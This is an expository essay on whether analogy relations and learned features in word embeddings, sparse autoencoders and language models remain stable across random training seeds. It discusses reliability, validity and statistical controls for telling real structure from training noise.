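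For one pair of models in the vec2vec results, a simpler method that matched the two sets of vectors as a whole had a mean cosine of 0.85 with the correct vectors, compared with 0.87 for vec2vec. Yet the simpler method almost never ranked the correct vector first, while vec2vec did so 95% of the time. The vectors for passages from one source can all point in roughly the same direction, so a vector can be close to the correct one but even closer to thousands of wrong ones.

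### Analogies in current models

Testing analogies in a language model requires choices that word2vec does not, because a word has a different vector in every layer and context. Much of each vector may also be unrelated to the relation being tested. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, ran the 2013 analogy test on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B, putting a phrase such as "She travelled to" before each place name. Accuracy was 47% on the raw hidden states and 80% after a transformation built from the parts of the model that copy word meanings. For grammatical relations such as "code" and "coding", a transformation built from the parts that copy exact tokens often worked better. These scores are not comparable with word2vec's because the candidate answers were limited to the words in each category.

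Whole sentences can form analogies too. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" and tested several models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. In their account, each word contributes a vector that depends on the word and its role, so replacing the subject "actor" with "linguist" adds the same difference whatever the verb and object are. In ModernBERT, a recent BERT-type model, the offsets for matching replacements had an average cosine of 0.89. Zhang and McCoy allowed the input sentences as possible answers, which avoids the main objection to the 2013 scoring, but sentences built from one template are much more uniform than ordinary word pairs.

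A model may also answer analogies well without obvious parallelograms inside it. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave 846 word analogies to six models released in 2025 and asked people to rate the answers. People gave higher ratings to answers that formed better parallelograms in GloVe vectors. Parallelograms in the models' hidden states predicted the ratings much less well, with standardised effects of 0.03 to 0.09 compared with 0.19 for GloVe. Liu and colleagues take this to suggest that the models need not represent analogies as parallelograms. Feucht's result suggests the parallelograms may instead exist but be hard to see in raw hidden states. Each model answered every question 40 times, but always from the same trained copy, so the study does not measure variation between seeds.

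Training choices can determine whether an analogy appears at all. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small models on two groups of invented entities with matching relations, then tested whether the models could find an entity's counterpart in the other group. Successful models did this by adding nearly the same vector to each entity, much as the vector-offset method does. A moderate penalty on large weights made the ability appear sooner, but a strong one prevented it. Models with 128 or 256 numbers per vector were more likely to succeed than those with 64 or 512. The results are averages over three seeds, which can hide instability. An average of 67% could come from three runs at 67%, or from two perfect runs and one complete failure.

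In larger experiments, too, training settings change the geometry of embeddings without a matching change in performance. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 models with different settings and measured how evenly their output embeddings use the available dimensions. Among models of the same size with nearly the same loss, evenness ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. Batch size and the penalty on large weights strongly affected it.

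### The missing test

Nobody appears to have compared how versions of one language model pretrained from different seeds answer the same analogy questions. *RelBERT* (2023) reports analogy scores for three seeds of a model that turns word pairs into relation vectors, and these scores varied considerably more than those for relation classification. However, the seeds affected only the fine-tuning of an existing language model.

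*PolyPythias* (2025) has the right design but other questions. It covers fifty pretraining runs of Pythia, in which the seed sets both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. On school science questions and other tasks, it compares each seed's individual answers with those of one reference seed, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

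If two runs are each 70% accurate and 20% of answers change between them, the observed agreement is 80%. Chance alone would give 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, so kappa is only 0.52.

The fifty models are public, so an analogy test would require no new training. The layer, the prompt and the treatment of words that span several tokens would have to be the same for every seed, since Feucht's scores depend heavily on such choices. Asking each question in words as well as by vector arithmetic would also be useful, because Liu's results suggest that the two methods can give different answers. The largest of these models has only 410 million parameters, though, and Fehlauer found that agreement between seeds improves with size. Unstable answers from these models would therefore not show that much larger models are equally unstable.

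## Whether a relation that changes between runs is meaningless

An analogy relation that appears in one training run but not in the next can still be a correct finding about the first run's embedding, because the second run produces a different embedding. If the relation is taken as evidence about the corpus, however, the runs are repeated measurements of the same text, and disagreement between them is measurement error.

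### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its user claims it measures. Embeddings provide examples of all four combinations:

| Measurement | Claim | Reliable | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of nationality adjectives | "French" and "Danish" occur in similar contexts | yes | yes |
| Accuracy on plural questions | The offset from singular to plural is consistent | yes | no |
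| One run's answer to a Finnish analogy question | The text supports this answer best | no | on average |
| "Lazzaroni" as the closest neighbour of "romantic" | This is what "romantic" meant around 1900 | no | no |

Accuracy on plurals is a poor measure of the offset because Linzen got 70% of the answers right without using one. In Finnish, by contrast, averaging eight fastText runs raised accuracy by eight points, so single runs probably vary around answers that are better than their own.

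An unreliable measurement can thus be valid on average, but a single run has limited value. Let r be the correlation between the results of two runs. If the runs' errors are independent, the results of one run cannot have a correlation above √r with any property of the text. Averaging n runs raises the reliability to

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.36, one run can reach a correlation of at most 0.6. Averaging 20 runs raises the reliability to 0.92 and the maximum correlation to 0.96. Averaging does not help with the plural questions, because the problem there is the measure itself.

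### The case for dismissing it

Suppose a historian studies a corpus by training an embedding on it twice, changing only the random seed. If a relation appears in one run but not the other, the text alone cannot explain the difference, because the seed contains no information about the text. The historian would report opposite findings depending on which run they used, so the finding depends on luck and supports no claim about the corpus, still less about the language.

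The fact that a relation makes sense is weak evidence that the text supports it, because people can make sense of a great many relations. If a researcher checks 1,000 relations that the text does not support, and each has a 5% chance of appearing in any one run, a single run will contain about 50 false relations, and the researcher can publish the most interesting ones. If false relations appear independently in each run, the expected number that appear in all of three runs is only 0.125.

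The argument that a relation is meaningless if it changes between runs is sound for a single relation found in a single run, but weaker when the relation recurs in some runs and not others. If a relation appears in 70 of 100 runs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so another 100 runs should give a similar share. That share is a repeatable fact about the text and the training recipe together. A relation that appears in 70% of runs has much more support than one that appears in 5%, even though both are sometimes absent. A relation can also be counted as absent only because the expected word, such as "queen", fell from first place to second in a near-tie.

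### Several adequate solutions

The opposing view is that training may have several good solutions, and each run learns one of them. The training objective does not determine the cosines between word vectors, so two embeddings can fit a text equally well and have different cosines. A relation could be a real part of what one run learned even if it does not appear in every run.

Arithmetic on a seven-hour clock shows how this can happen. The numbers 0 to 6 are placed in order around a circle, with each number a at an angle of a × 360/7 degrees. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum on the clock. This also works if every angle is multiplied by three, which puts the numbers in the order 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. The neighbours of 1 are 0 and 2 on the first circle but 3 and 6 on the second. The neighbour overlap for 1 is therefore zero, yet both circles give the right sum for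 every pair of numbers. The multiplier, 1 or 3, is the frequency of the arrangement.

Yao and colleagues found this kind of variation in their addition networks. They trained ten networks on ordinary addition and ten on clock addition, each from a different random seed. Each network adds the vectors of the two input numbers, applies a non-linear function and predicts the answer.

To see whether the vectors reflected the data, they used the training examples to compile a table for each number, recording how often each answer occurs with each possible partner. Weighting the partners by a cosine wave of a given frequency reduces each table to one vector. They compared the cosine similarities between these vectors with those between the learned embeddings, one frequency at a time. The best-matching frequency varied across seeds in both tasks, and the shape of each embedding closely resembled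 the pattern in the data at its own frequency. In one clock-addition run, the frequency was 19, and the numbers 1, 20 and 39 followed one another around a ring.

A neighbour-overlap test would have made these embeddings look arbitrary, although each matched a pattern that anyone can calculate from the data without training a network. The clock task also gives some evidence that the networks need such patterns. Every number in that task has the same distribution of answers, so only the joint statistics of answer and partner distinguish the numbers. When Yao and colleagues used a non-linear function too simple to capture those statistics, the network could not learn the task, and all the number vectors collapsed into one direction.

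The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because Yao and colleagues chose the frequency after training. They picked the best match among all frequencies above 10, and the best of many candidates will always fit to some degree. A fairer test would compare this match with the best one found after randomly swapping the numbers' vectors. Clock arithmetic is also an unusually favourable case, because it has many interchangeable arrangements, and ordinary words seldom have such exact symmetries. The experiment therefore shows that structure can be real even when it varies between runs, but it does not show that most analogies that vary between runs reflect real structure.

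### Two descriptions of one model

Sparse autoencoders provide evidence from real language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a language model's hidden state h as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + …

The vectors e are called features, b is a constant, and most of the strengths z are zero. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. When they retrain a sparse autoencoder, the language model stays the same, so only the description of it can change.

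Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. In a smaller model, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting which passages would activate the feature, but the feature's counterpart in the other run had quite a different meaning, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the set of features an autoencoder finds is a useful way to divide up the model's activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

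In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the seventh layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. For every feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable.

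Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by removing features from each group and measuring how well the rest reconstructed the hidden state, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from the reconstruction. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of their automatic descriptions and 11% of those for stable features.

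Features that vary between seeds matter less, which is a reason to dismiss them, but they are not simply noise. If several true features lie in one plane, different runs may describe that plane using different directions that work about equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data that had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

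Something similar may happen in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features described another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main directions did. But this is much less striking than a shared plane, because the unstable features effectively fill about 60% of the available dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a vector's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

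They also trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well. An untrained network still carries some information about which token it received, so a feature can respond to a particular word without reflecting anything the model learned. If a feature doesn't reappear in other runs, a convincing interpretation is therefore not enough to show that it is meaningful.

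Models can also perform similarly while learning different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but on one model only 2% of features closely matched those of the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The paper proves that more data will make the features converge if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best set of features. Without that condition, two runs could perform equally well and keep different features however much data they had.

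### Stable results can be wrong

A program that gave every word the same vector would be perfectly stable but useless. Less extreme methods can also gain stability by capturing less. In Gerasimov's comparison, 0.3% of the features in an older type of sparse autoencoder were unstable, compared with 10% in the main type with about the same number active at once. But the older type explained 83% of the variance in the hidden states, while the main type explained 89%.

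A result can also repeat because every repetition contains the same hidden choice. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, studied lenses, which translate a language model's intermediate hidden states into tokens. Some lenses learn the translation from a corpus, and researchers have used the resulting tokens to judge whether a model works internally in English. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text disagreed about the top token for every prompt, while lenses refitted on text in the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. Anyone who refitted the lens only on English text would have found its output reliable, and might have mistaken a property of the lens for a property of the model.

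The best-known case with word embeddings concerns "laws" of semantic change. In 2016, William Hamilton and colleagues trained embeddings on texts from successive periods and measured how far each word's vector moved. They proposed a law of conformity, under which frequent words change meaning more slowly than rare ones. Their estimates of the effect of frequency were all negative, ranging from −1.26 to −0.27.

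Noise can produce the same pattern. Suppose two words keep their meanings between two periods, but each estimated vector is the true vector plus a random error at right angles to it. If the error is e times as long as the true vector, and the errors in the two periods are independent and at right angles to each other, the cosine between the two estimates is 1/(1 + e²). The cosine is 0.96 for a common word with e = 0.2 and 0.74 for a rare word with e = 0.6. Measured by one minus the cosine, the rare word appears to have changed about seven times as much as the common one, and a new training run would show the same tendency.

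Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, therefore proposed a stricter standard. A law of change should hold for the real sequence of texts, but disappear or weaken in a matched control where no change can have occurred. They made the control by mixing the texts from all periods and dividing them at random into batches. Frequency still predicted apparent change from batch to batch, and it explained only 8 percentage points less of the variance than it did for the real periods. They concluded that the effect might be real but was far smaller than Hamilton's team had claimed. They also argued that researchers cannot assess frequency as an independent factor with the kind of word representations analysed in the paper.

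Averaging runs removes some of the noise, as Rettenmeier found with American English. The table shows how much of the variance in apparent change frequency explained, among words that occurred at least 500 times in both of the periods compared:

| Method | Decades, 1 run | Random batches, 1 run | Decades, 32 runs | Random batches, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 30% | 7% | 31% | 0% |
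| GloVe | 61% | 45% | 62% | 25% |
| fastText | 20% | 11% | 35% | 8% |

Averaging widened the gap between real decades and random batches from 23 to 31 points for word2vec, from 16 to 37 for GloVe and from 9 to 27 for fastText. Rettenmeier takes this as support for the law of conformity, at least in American English between 1800 and 2000. The wider gap makes training noise an unlikely explanation for the whole effect. But mixing the texts into random batches also evens out their subject matter, so the control cannot separate changes in a word's meaning from changes in what people wrote about.

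GloVe's 25% is the clearest example here of a stable result that is wrong. It comes from averages of 32 runs, so another 32 would probably give a similar figure, but words cannot change meaning between random batches. A likely reason for the error is that all the runs for a batch used the same documents. Averaging removes the randomness of training but not the chance differences between the batches' documents, which affect rare words most. This cannot be the full explanation, because word2vec used the same batches and showed no remaining effect.

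### Testing whether a relation is more than noise

The vector-offset method takes a single word pair as its example, so a pair that works by chance can look like a relation. A better test uses held-out pairs. With 40 countries and their capitals, for example, the average offset from 20 of them can be used to find the capitals of the other 20. The result should clearly beat the nearest-neighbour score, for the reason Linzen gave.

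He and colleagues ran a similar test on words with several senses. They chose the features that best separated the senses in one set of sentences, then used those features to identify the sense in new sentences. Average accuracy was between 80% and 92% on three models. It fell to about 41% when they shuffled the sense labels before choosing the features, which shows that the choice of features mattered.

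For analogies, the matching control is to pair the words at random. This doesn't change the average offset, which equals the average capital vector minus the average country vector however the words are paired. If two countries are at (0, 0) and (0, 4) and their capitals are at (1, 0) and (1, 4), the correct offsets are both (1, 0). Swapping the capitals gives offsets of (1, 4) and (1, −4), which also average to (1, 0). The average therefore shows only the direction from countries in general to capitals in general. To tell which capital belongs to which country, a researcher has to check how well the separate offsets agree. Their cosine is 1 with the correct pairs and −0.88 with the swapped ones. With real vectors, a researcher could shuffle the pairs 999 times and check whether the correct pairing gives better agreement than every shuffled one. If there were no real pairing, the chance of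 that result would be 1 in 1,000.

A relation that passes these tests is present in the embedding, but may have come from something other than the way words occur together. Training on the same corpus with all its words in random order can reveal this, because shuffling removes patterns of co-occurrence but keeps word frequencies the same. FastText would probably still place "walked" near "walking", because their spellings overlap. A relation that survives the shuffle is not evidence about how words are used. Dubossarsky's control applies the same idea to documents to test for change over time.

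Uncertainty estimates show whether there is enough text to support a particular comparison. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* introduces GloVe-V, a method for estimating the variance of GloVe vectors from how sparse the underlying data is. Researchers can use these estimates to test whether noise could explain a difference in similarity between two word pairs, a difference in performance between two models, or a measured bias.

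Suppose "queen" has a cosine of 0.72 with the target of an analogy and "princess" has 0.70. If the standard error of the difference is 0.015, the gap is only 1.3 standard errors, and the text is not enough to determine which word should rank first. The calculation needs the standard error of the difference because an error in the target affects both cosines.

GloVe-V takes much less computation than training on many bootstrapped corpora, but it holds the context vectors fixed, which leaves out part of the uncertainty, as Yrjänäinen and colleagues point out. It also does not work for rare words, which make up most of the vocabulary. With the context vectors fixed, finding a word's GloVe vector is a linear regression. A regression with 300 unknowns needs at least 300 observations, and a word that occurs near only 100 different words has only 100.

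None of these tests shows that a model uses the relation. To show that, researchers have to intervene on the model. They might add the offset from "man" to "woman" to a language model's hidden state and check whether its next prediction changes from "he" to "she", using random vectors of the same length as a control. A word embedding doesn't make such predictions by itself, so researchers would have to intervene on a program that uses it, such as a sentiment classifier. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) learn directions that respond to changes in meaning but not in wording. They report that these directions are reproducible, extend to new styles of paraphrase and affect a language model's predictions. They keep the language model's weights fixed while learning the directions, so their result does not show that a retrained model would have the same ones.

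If an intervention has no effect, the relation may still be real. Another part of the model may carry the same information, so removing one copy changes little.

### Four kinds of claim

The tests support claims of different scope:

| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | This embedding relates countries to their capitals | Held-out pairs and random pairs; an intervention if the claim is that the model uses the relation |
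| A training recipe | Word2vec with these settings usually learns the relation from this text | Many seeds, with the share of runs in which the relation appears |
| A corpus | These documents use the words in a way that reflects the relation | Agreement across seeds and preferably methods, a shuffled-text control and an uncertainty estimate |
| A language | English usage in general reflects the relation | The same result in several independently collected corpora |

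A relation found in only one run is at most a lead to follow up when studying a corpus or a language, but it can still be a meaningful property of a single model. If a company uses one embedding to sort job applications, and that embedding links "engineer" to men, the link can affect applicants even if no other seed would reproduce it. Retraining may remove the link, but it cannot refute the claim that the original embedding contains it.

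English speakers may use a relation consistently even if it doesn't appear in every run, because a small corpus may mention it too rarely for word2vec to learn it every time. In that case, the relation should appear more often as the corpus grows. If it remains just as erratic, the cause is more likely to be the training method or the existence of several solutions that fit the text.
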